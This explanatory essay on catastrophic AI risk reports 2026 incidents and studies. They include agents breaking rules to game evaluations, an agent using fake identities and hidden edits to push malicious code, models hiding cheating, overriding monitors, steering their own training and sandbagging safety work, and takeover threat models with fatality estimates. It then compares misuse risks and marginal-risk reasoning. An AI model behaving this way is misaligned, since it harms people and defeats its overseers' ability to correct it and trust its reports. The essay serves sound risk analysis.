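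Newer models seem to be making it harder to assume that a model behaves the same in audits as it does at work. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses simulated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which investigators read the model's internal activity. They found that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting how the model's choices changed. If test awareness makes a model more careful, its behaviour will look better in audits than at work, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

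The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, similarly concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. This doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about its July 2026 models, but it is a good reason not to extend that claim to the models of 2027.

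### The incidents of July 2026

During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The evaluation used about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI also disclosed that on 19 July five agents, building on other agents' work, ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

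Relying on some agents to report the others would have been difficult here, because more than half of them took part. The case also shows how copies can fail together without a secret plan. The agents had similar training and the same task, and once one found a way through, the others could read about it.

The second case took place at AISI between 25 and 28 July. AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where an agent had to find a protected piece of data. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as was then common practice. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

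In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

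Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected. That rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere. AISI had removed safeguards that customers cannot remove, and the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used.

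Nobody had told the agents either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks such near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but the behaviour also appeared in runs where the model had everything it needed to solve the task legitimately.

It is also unclear whether the model knew that its targets were real. AISI returned to this question in October by replaying the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, although the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Confusion about what was real therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also remarked more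 often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

### Finishing the task or pursuing a lasting aim

The agents in both cases broke rules to do better on a task. An AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain lasting control over human society, would probably require a more lasting motive, such as an aim that a model keeps across tasks and protects from correction. An agent that cheats on a test may stop breaking rules when the test ends, while one with a lasting hostile aim might pass the test honestly because good behaviour would earn it more trust and access.

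According to AISI, Mythos 5 acted as it did because it was trying to solve the challenge it had been set. It kept looking for a way through and deceived people when that seemed useful. It explored its surroundings but did not try to break out of the isolated test environment or attack AISI's own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, along with poor operational security. On this reading, developers have a serious but familiar problem. They can set clearer limits, stop rewarding models for cheating and restrict what agents can access.

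People who are more worried about takeover accept most of this account but draw a different conclusion. The agents shared resources, concealed what they had done and worked around obstacles, though no one had given them a hostile aim. This is roughly how Carlsmith argues a system intent on some goal would behave. A longer, more open-ended task would give an agent more reasons to behave this way. An agent running a company's AI research for a year might do much of what people fear from an AI with a lasting aim, just to finish the task.

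An experiment in Anthropic's August report bears on this disagreement. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek a high score by any means, then watched how it behaved in unfamiliar settings. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model cheated more when there was a score or a grader, and if it learned that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the evidence or override the monitor. It still looked fairly well aligned when there was no sign of a score or grader. So the training did not produce general hostility, which supports the narrower reading. But the model had learned to pursue the score for its own sake in at least some settings. It also cheated significantly less when the researchers presented a task as a test for cheating, so tests of that kind alone would have made it look safer than it was.

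Some models have also shown early signs of trying to influence their own training, which N8 Programs (2026), in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, calls "sparks of scheming". Claude Fable 5.2 tried to steer its training to preserve its values, and GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research. A Chinese model, GLM-5.3, reasoned about how training would change it, but its stated worry was that rewarding dishonest answers would make later versions worse. N8 Programs argues that motives like these are far from those of the malicious schemer in the usual scenarios.

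The motives are somewhat reassuring if the written reasoning reflects them accurately. The behaviour is less reassuring, because developers rely on training to correct mistakes in a model's values. A model that protects good values from change could protect slightly wrong ones in the same way, and would presumably believe they were good.

Models might cause a catastrophe without having a lasting aim. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for concentrating on deliberate harm when much of the damage in the OpenAI case was incidental. The agents corrupted part of OpenAI's training process while pursuing a different goal. If that happened during the training of a far more capable model, the model could end up with aims that neither its developers nor the agents had chosen.

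### Personal estimates and the case for doubt

Several well-known researchers have given their own probabilities, usually without publishing a calculation. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has given a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years.

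These figures describe different events over different periods. A takeover could leave many people alive, and people could cause extinction by misusing AI. Spreading each estimate evenly over its period at least corrects for the periods' different lengths.

| Person | Event | Period | Estimate | Constant yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | AI takeover | 10 years | 35% | 4.2% |
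| Hubinger | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1.0% |
| Hinton | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | 0.35–0.74% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2022 to 2070 | Over 10% | Over 0.2% |

Hubinger and Carlsmith both put the risk at "over 10%", but Hubinger's figure implies nearly five times as much risk per year. None of them would expect the risk to be the same every year. It is probably concentrated in the years when AI systems first become able to take control, so much of the disagreement may be about when those years will come.

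All four work on AI or its risks, and people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to choose a career in preventing one. That is a reason to be cautious about averaging their estimates, though it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

Among the sceptics, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that an AI takeover is only about 1% likely. They reason that people raise children and supervise employees without being able to see or alter their brains, whereas developers can inspect every number in a model, test it in millions of situations and adjust it directly when it does something they dislike. Models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of human values, and they probably absorb those values well before they can plot against anyone. On this view, many conceivable aims would lead a system to seek power, but that is weak evidence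 about which aims training produces.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on institutions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's ability from its power, which depends on what people let it control. An organisation will normally want to see a system work reliably on small jobs before trusting it with important ones, so a model that pursues its instructions in destructive ways should fail early, when it can do little harm. Even when alignment fails, ordinary security can limit the damage by giving each system only the access it needs and having other systems monitor it.

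The July incidents give some support to both sceptical arguments. The agents' misconduct was crude enough for investigators to reconstruct, a human reviewer stopped the worst attempt, and AISI and Anthropic have since tightened their procedures. If small, visible failures continue to come before large ones, developers will have many chances to learn before anyone gives models control of something vital.

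But the institutions involved in July were among the most safety-conscious in the field, and they still gave capable agents more access than they could supervise. AISI admits that it once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Commercial pressure would make such lapses more likely in an ordinary company. The argument from direct control also assumes that training and testing reveal what a model would do when it matters, and this assumption weakens as models become better at recognising tests. Developers can also read every number in a model without understanding what the numbers do.

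Minor failures may not come first as a warning. A model that understood the consequences of getting caught might behave well long after it became able to do serious harm, and act only when it expected to succeed. Anthropic lists a sudden change in models' abilities or inclinations among the limitations of its report. Mowshowitz compares such a model to people who put off an irreversible move until they are sure of winning or about to lose the chance. A sceptic can fairly reply that this theory predicts good behaviour from both safe and dangerous models, which makes it very hard to test.

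Evidence like that from July is unlikely to settle the matter, because people's initial estimates of the risk differ so much. If everyone agreed that such incidents were twice as likely in a world heading for an AI takeover as in one that was not, someone who began at 1% should move to about 2%, and someone who began at 35% to about 52%.

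## How severity changes the ranking

Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at only 1% may still rank it above every kind of misuse, because a takeover could be so much worse. The ranking also depends on how bad an outcome has to be to count. As that threshold rises from dozens of deaths to extinction, misaligned models tend to rank higher and small actors lower.

### Where catastrophe begins

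California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, is low. SB 53 as enacted requires all the harm to come from a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). An earlier draft set the number of people at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act also began at 100, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the state later amended it to match California.

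The California law also covers harm only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. Nearly all the extra cyber damage that Anterola and colleagues expect from the least skilled attackers would fall outside the law, because no single fraud or infection would come close to $1 billion. A state that closely supervised its AI hackers could do far more than $1 billion of damage without meeting the definition. The law also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, so it might not cover a president who used AI to seize power by arguably legal steps.

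All three sources could plausibly injure or kill more than 50 people. Small actors arguably rank first at this threshold, because there are so many of them and an attack doesn't have to spread to reach it. The threshold still isn't trivial. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack killed 13 people, so it could have qualified only through serious injuries.

COVID-19's death toll is a much higher threshold. Countries have reported about seven million deaths, and estimates based on excess mortality are well above that. A small group could probably kill that many people only with a contagious pathogen. Righetti's central estimates imply about 2.6 million deaths per epidemic, so a typical epidemic in his model would fall short. States could reach the threshold with a pathogen or a nuclear war. A misaligned model could reach it during an attempt to take control, even if the attempt failed.

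| Threshold | Small actors | States and other well-resourced actors | Misaligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Plausible, with many possible attackers | Plausible, and some already have the weapons | Plausible if a model controls something dangerous |
| A pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 | Plausible only with a contagious pathogen | Plausible through a pathogen or nuclear war | Plausible through a weapon or a takeover attempt |
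| Extinction | Very hard without extraordinary help | Very hard, and few governments would want it | Very hard, but easier after a takeover |
| Permanent loss of control | Unlikely without control of leading AI systems | Plausible through a human takeover | Plausible through an AI takeover |

The entries are rough judgements about what each source could do. The outcome in the last row might not involve many deaths, so measuring severity only by lives lost would miss much of what people fear from a takeover.

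### When rare events dominate the average

Harm is heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for much of the average. You can check this by estimating how much rarer events become each time the death toll rises tenfold. If they become 20 times rarer, each tenfold step adds half as much expected harm as the one before, and small events account for most of the total. If they become only five times rarer, each step adds twice as much, and the largest events contribute more than all the smaller ones together.

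Suppose events can kill 100 people, 1,000 people and so on, in tenfold steps, up to a billion. Small actors have a 10% chance each year of killing 100 people, and that chance becomes 20 times smaller with each step. Misaligned models have only a 1% chance each year of killing 100 people, but their chance becomes just five times smaller with each step. The totals below leave out every event above a chosen size.

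| Largest event counted | Expected yearly deaths, small actors | Expected yearly deaths, misaligned models |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | 17.5 | 7 |
| 1 million deaths | 19.4 | 31 |
| 1 billion deaths | 19.9 | 255 |

Small actors lead in expected deaths by more than two to one when the analysis counts only events that kill up to 10,000 people, but misaligned models lead by almost 13 to one when it includes events that kill up to a billion. Half of the models' 255 expected deaths a year come from a billion-death event with a yearly chance of about 1 in 8 million.

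The historical record would be a poor guide to such a risk. In 99 centuries out of 100, no misaligned model in this example would kill more than 10,000 people in one event. The average over those 99 centuries would be about seven deaths a year, while the expected number is 255 a year.

However, the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. If events caused by misaligned models became ten times rarer with each step, every step would contribute one expected death a year, for a total of eight. Small actors would then rank first at every cut-off. Nobody can measure whether the factor is five or ten, so a sceptic can reasonably object to using it to allocate a budget.

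The way harm grows is a reason to expect heavier tails from some causes than from others. Fraud and chemical attacks take more work for each additional victim. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, and a misaligned model that gained money and computers could use them to gain more. In this respect, biological misuse resembles misalignment more than it resembles other crimes by small actors.

### Could AI kill everyone?

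The top of such a distribution matters only if events that large can happen. RAND examined the most extreme case in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI system could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would try.

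They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI system launched all 12,000-plus of the world's warheads, people are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone. Burning the most fuel-dense areas would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

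The team considered pathogens a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to killing everyone, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which an attacker would have to find and kill separately.

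Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction either, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, though someone would have to make that much without international monitors stopping them.

Vermeer writes that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after human society collapsed. He thinks that someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps by accident, but that the extinction itself could not be accidental.

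These results count against small actors and, to a lesser extent, states as causes of extinction. Few people would want to hunt down the last survivors, and anyone who did would be one of those survivors. The study is less useful for estimating how often a disaster would kill almost everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes such events, so RAND's hypothetical plague that kills 99.99% of people would count in its classification but not in RAND's.

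In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, argued that RAND gave no reason why a highly capable AI system should limit itself to three methods. Its stronger argument was that a system could take control first and kill people later. Taking control might require few deaths. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI system in permanent control could then take as long as it needed to cause extinction.

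The Dutch example makes taking control look too easy. Germany had already invaded, so the figure leaves out the soldiers who died and the army that made the threat credible. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany, and a permanent takeover would have to leave no country able to do that. A commenter objected that RAND had deliberately studied extinction and that the Observatory had changed the question. The objection is fair, but a planner needs answers to both questions.

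### Rating likelihood and severity separately

A single expected-harm figure can hide whether a scenario ranks high because it is likely or because it would be severe. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, scores disaster scenarios separately for plausibility and severity, each from 1 to 10. Severity is the chance of an existential catastrophe if the scenario occurs, with 10 meaning certainty.

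| Scenario | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 60 Second War: the United States and China fight over Taiwan with weapons worse than nuclear ones | 4 | 9 |
| Catalytic Conflict: a faulty Russian AI monitoring system sets off a nuclear war with NATO | 5 | 7 |
| 21st Century Visigoths: terrorists get cheap weapons of mass destruction and release a pandemic | 5 | 8 |
| 2084: China uses AI to conquer the world and impose totalitarian rule | 2 | 6 |
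| Misaligned Metrics: unreliable AI spreads through business and government | 7 | 2 |

Martin says the scores come from "our initial intuition and judgement". He also assumes a world ten to twenty years ahead in which AI has developed gradually and people still direct it. He deliberately left out takeover by misaligned AI, so the scores can be used to rank kinds of misuse against each other, but not against misalignment.

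Martin concludes that war is the biggest threat overall, because past wars show how mass destruction happens and specific AI technologies could make war more likely. The scores don't clearly support this. Multiplying plausibility by severity gives the terrorist scenario 40, ahead of the two wars at 36 and 35. Such small differences mean little, because a plausibility score of 4 needn't represent twice the probability of a 2. Martin also accepts that mass terrorism may be comparable to war.

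Some of the severity scores are also hard to reconcile with other judgements. The terrorist scenario gets 8 out of 10, yet Martin writes in his summary that it seems unlikely to lead to existential catastrophe by itself. The nuclear war in Catalytic Conflict gets a 7, although RAND thinks people would survive one. That score is compatible with RAND's view only if survivors would probably never rebuild a flourishing civilisation, and Martin notes that shelters could preserve the knowledge to do so.

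A lower severity threshold would change the ranking. If severity meant the chance of killing as many people as COVID-19, the terrorist attack, Catalytic Conflict and the 60 Second War would all score close to 10. Their order would then depend on plausibility, and the terrorist attack and Catalytic Conflict would rank above the 60 Second War, which has the highest severity score in the original ratings.

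### How many people would an AI takeover kill?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people then living would die in expectation, and that there would be about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort". He also counts as deaths some changes short of physical death, such as altering a person's mind against their will so much that they become someone else.

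Most of the danger in his account doesn't require an AI system with the goal of killing people. This conflicts with Vermeer's view that extinction could not happen by accident. After a takeover, AI systems might expand industry so fast that they boiled the oceans or took apart the biosphere for materials. People would die as a side effect unless the systems' goals gave at least slight weight to keeping them alive.

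AI systems that cared only slightly about people might still spare them, because doing so would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. He gives about an 85% chance that they would have some motive to spare people, whether from their own values or because aliens or other powerful beings would reward them for it. But they might be impatient, compete too fiercely with each other or never get round to it. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%.

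The takeover itself could also kill people if mass death made it easier to win or keep power. If industrial expansion didn't cause extinction, Greenblatt estimates that this would kill about a quarter of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction. Systems that wanted to kill people add another 4%. Across all causes, the extinction estimates add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings total expected deaths to about half of all people.

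One commenter doubted the first step, putting the chance that the systems would care about people even a little at 10–15% at most. The commenter argued that anyone able to give an AI system real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees about intermediate death tolls, arguing that they are unlikely. Levin expects people to resist as the oceans heated up, and either defeat the AI systems early or provoke them into exterminating humanity. Deaths could also rise very suddenly once hospitals, power grids and armies failed. Levin compares this to fatal airliner crashes. About half of them kill everyone on board, and few kill around half. On this view, the expected death toll from a takeover is about 89% of people.

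For someone who counts only lives, this disagreement matters much less than the chance of takeover. With a world population of 8.2 billion, a 1% chance of takeover gives 41 million expected deaths using Greenblatt's estimate of the death rate and 73 million using Levin's. Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover gives over 1.4 billion even with Greenblatt's lower death rate. Both Greenblatt and Levin say their disagreement should rarely change what people do.

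### Might a human takeover be worse?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note, that a human takeover is not clearly preferable to an AI takeover. One reason to prefer a human takeover is that a person who used AI to seize the world would probably want other people to remain alive, if only to rule them.

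He expects future AI systems, on average, to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life often does too, whereas developers reward AI systems for being honest and kind and can monitor them far more closely.

The comparison has to be between the people and AI systems that would take over the world, because they aren't typical. Davidson thinks people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and that some would be sadistic or vengeful. If an AI system took over, something would also have gone badly wrong in its training. He thinks the failure might mostly affect its willingness to accept human control, and that the system could still have fairly good aims.

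The proportion of power-seizing AI systems that are hostile depends heavily on how likely kind systems are to seize power. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of AI systems have kind values and 5% have hostile ones, and that a hostile system has a 50% chance of seizing power if it can. If a kind system has a 0.1% chance of doing so, about 96% of the systems that seize power will be hostile. If a kind system has a 10% chance, because it thinks it could run the world better, only about 21% will be hostile, even though the average values of AI systems are the same.

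Davidson adds that an AI system able to take over would be very capable and less likely to make an enormous mistake, though a human ruler could avoid the same mistakes by taking an AI system's advice. But he also says future models may learn mainly from automated tasks that reward productivity, which could give them drives that lead them to waste much of the future on things people don't value. Overall, he was leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

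In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Evan Hubinger replied that the claim was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. If alignment is hard, an AI takeover is more likely and the system that takes over would have worse values. He expected more training that rewards only results, which he thought would make alignment harder. Another commenter argued that a sufficiently capable system would behave well in training whatever its goals, in which case Davidson's starting premise would not hold.

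In other replies, one commenter argued that almost no competent person wants to kill everyone, and that as long as people exist, they might someday live under a better government. A critic answered that every ruler so far has needed other people, and even Hitler needed an inner circle, but a dictator with AI workers, soldiers and companions might have little reason to keep anyone else alive. The first commenter thought that most human desires, including a tyrant's, are about other humans, and that AI companions wouldn't satisfy them.

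People who replied also disagreed about how far a tyrant's cruelty would extend. Some thought a dictator would make life dreadful nearby but care little about distant planets, where people might live well. Others pointed out that plenty of people have ugly ideas about how everyone, everywhere, ought to live.

Davidson's case seems strongest against the assumption that human control is good no matter who has it. It is weaker as a ranking of human and AI takeover, because it relies on optimism about the values of AIs that developers have failed to control. A planner who doubts that optimism can still take human takeover seriously, since the argument about who seizes power doesn't depend on it.

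### Future generations and recovery

For someone who cares only about people alive today, a plague that kills 99.99% of them is nearly as bad as extinction. But extinction is far worse if future generations matter equally, because the plague's 800,000 survivors might have trillions of descendants. On that view, whether a society can recover matters more than how many people die at first.

Suppose a severe pandemic, a human takeover and an AI takeover each have a 5% chance this century. The pandemic would kill 100 million people, with only a 0.1% chance that civilisation would never recover. The human takeover would kill 10 million and have a 50% chance of becoming permanent, which would destroy 80% of the future's value. The AI takeover would kill four billion and destroy 90% of that value.

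| Event | Expected deaths | Expected loss of the future's value |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 million | 0.005% |
| Human takeover | 500,000 | 2% |
| AI takeover | 200 million | 4.5% |

Human takeover ranks last by deaths but far ahead of the pandemic by its effect on the future. If the AI system had values closer to those Davidson hopes for and destroyed only 30% of the future's value, its expected loss would fall to 1.5%, below that of human takeover, though it would still cause by far the most deaths. Someone who cares about both living and future people therefore has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

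*Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias* argues that human disempowerment is bad for the long-term future only if people would have created a better future than whoever replaced them. A takeover would still harm the people living through it, many of whom would lose their freedom or their lives.

The figure for human takeover also depends on how permanent the takeover would be. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century but only a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To damage the very long-term future, a dictator would have to make collapse almost impossible. AI might do this by enforcing the dictator's wishes indefinitely, but new technology has also overturned many governments that seemed secure. Extinction is permanent without any enforcement, which is the main reason some people who value future generations still rank it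 as worse than any form of tyranny.

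## What AI adds to each risk

A plague, a war or a coup could happen without AI, so the total expected harm from such events overstates AI's contribution. A better measure is how much AI changes that harm, which depends on what the analyst assumes the world would be like otherwise. For example, a chatbot appears to add much more risk if its users would otherwise rely on a public library than if they could use five rival chatbots.

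### Three baselines

Suppose a small group has a 10% chance of carrying out a certain attack with a new model's help. The invented figures below compare this with the group's chances in three other scenarios. The last scenario includes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Baseline | Chance of success in the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI of any kind | 2% | 8 percentage points |
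| Search engines, textbooks and existing software | 4% | 6 points |
| Other developers' models, including open-weight ones | 9.8% | 0.2 points |

All three answers are correct. A government considering limits on the whole technology needs the first. The second measures what chatbots add to the tools people already had. Most human trials measure something close to this, since their control groups can search the internet but can't use AI. The third measures what changes when one company releases one more model.

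Under the third baseline, the added risk also depends on the order in which models are released. If either of two equally capable models would raise the risk from 4% to 10% on its own, the first one released adds six percentage points and the second adds nothing.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a baseline "pre-AI" if it leaves out modern AI systems, and "post-AI" if it includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which they use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, does give a date for novel weapons. Its test is whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit, for example in a world with only the best AI of 2023. A fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with every release. If six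 generations of models each add one percentage point to an attacker's chances, a company that compares each model only with the last will never report the total increase of six points.

### Publishing a model's weights

A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to assess how much risk such a release adds. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and examines the existing defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk open weights would add, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the comparison can be with closed models or with older technologies,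 and that Kapoor and colleagues often found the existing evidence lacking.

They tried the method on two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders could use AI too. That finding is a poor guide to 2026, when AI agents have broken into real companies' systems. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk and few good defences. They also warned against using the method to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding the model.

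The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluators still don't systematically compare open models with the alternatives. It adds that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because users can train the model further and weaken its protections. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got past its safeguards.

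An open release also makes filters on closed models of similar ability much less protective, even if the filters work perfectly.

### When each developer counts only its own share

Developers can use comparisons with competitors to justify weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six large developers' safety frameworks referred to such comparisons. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another company released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. It would also have to stay more protective than the other company. That last condition is weak by itself, because a company whose filters stop 99% of dangerous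 requests could relax them until they stop only 51% if its rival's stop half.

Meta's February 2025 framework treated a model as critical only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each had a model that could enable the same attack, neither model would count as critical.

The usual justification is that an attacker can use the weaker product instead. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if attackers know the weaker product can help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. A terrorist may know of only the most famous chatbot, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together. A company would also need to know how capable its rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, which the rival may keep secret.

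This justification is even weaker for misalignment, because one company's dangerous model adds to the risk from another's. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. The newsletter post *marginal risk is bs* compares developers who use this justification to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That laboratory's conduct wouldn't be acceptable just because another was equally careless.

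When the risk from each developer is very high, though, the last one to join can add little to the total. A commenter on the post imagined developers who each have an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone. The first such system decides the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that it is misaligned. The chance of catastrophe is then 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third adds only 2.9 percentage points, even though it is just as likely as the first to build such a system.

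Small increases in risk can also add up. According to the post, if ten companies each add one percentage point of risk in a month, the total rises by ten points, and a company can make each increase look smaller by taking smaller steps. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about blame, using the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every operator liable, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to protect the worker.

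Anthropic counters that a careful developer can't solve this problem alone. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on leading models. That is a reasonable worry, but every company, careful or careless, can make the same argument.

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when the absolute risk is high, even if it adds little to that risk. If marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. In February 2026, Anthropic said its ratings for chemical and biological weapons applied both to the risk it added and to the risk if every developer behaved as it did.

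An earlier version of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, but let it lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that keeping that promise while relying on the exception would have given the company an incentive to understate its added risk. They prefer the new version's openness, though they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to promise less. A commenter on *responsible scaling policy v3* objected that political support for a pause depends partly on what developers tell the public. On that view, a developer shouldn't treat its competitors' behaviour as fixed when its own statements could help change the rules for all of them.

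### How much different actors gain

Novices can gain proportionally the most from AI because they start with so little. Righetti estimates that AI multiplies the risk from lone attackers without doctorates at least twentyfold, but only doubles the risk from those with doctorates. The gain also depends on whether lack of knowledge is what holds the attacker back. Anthropic concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can greatly speed up their development, whereas the main obstacle to nuclear and radiological weapons is access to materials.

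According to Anthropic, how much of an attack's harm to attribute to AI would depend on how far AI sped up or strengthened the attacker, and on what the attacker would have done without it. Suppose a novice with AI has a 10% chance of releasing a pathogen that kills 10,000 people, for 1,000 expected deaths. Without AI, the novice would have used a gun, with a 90% chance of killing ten people, for 9 expected deaths. AI then adds 991 expected deaths.

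Suppose an expert has the same 10% chance with AI but would have had an 8% chance without it. AI adds only 200 expected deaths. If the expert's attack succeeded, there would be about a one-in-five chance that it would have failed without AI, assuming that AI never turns a success into a failure. Investigators couldn't use the number of victims, or even a record of the expert's conversations with the model, to tell whether the attack would have failed without AI.

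Experts may gain little from help with planning. Specialists who tested Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic found that it increased the speed and breadth of research but didn't consistently produce new biological ideas. It also invented references and had trouble distinguishing valuable ideas from implausible ones. Newer models may be better at this.

AI can add much more where an actor already knows what to do but lacks the staff to do it. Suppose a government records 20 minutes of phone calls a day from each of a million people. Listening to all the calls would take nearly 42,000 people working eight-hour days. If AI transcribed the calls and selected one in a thousand for review, 42 people could listen to those.

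Large-scale hacking is similar. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, so the same team could have run five to ten times as many operations if human labour were the only limit. But a state with a good model of its own might gain almost nothing from another company's model. The marginal risk of that model would then be close to zero, even if AI as a whole had made the state far more dangerous.

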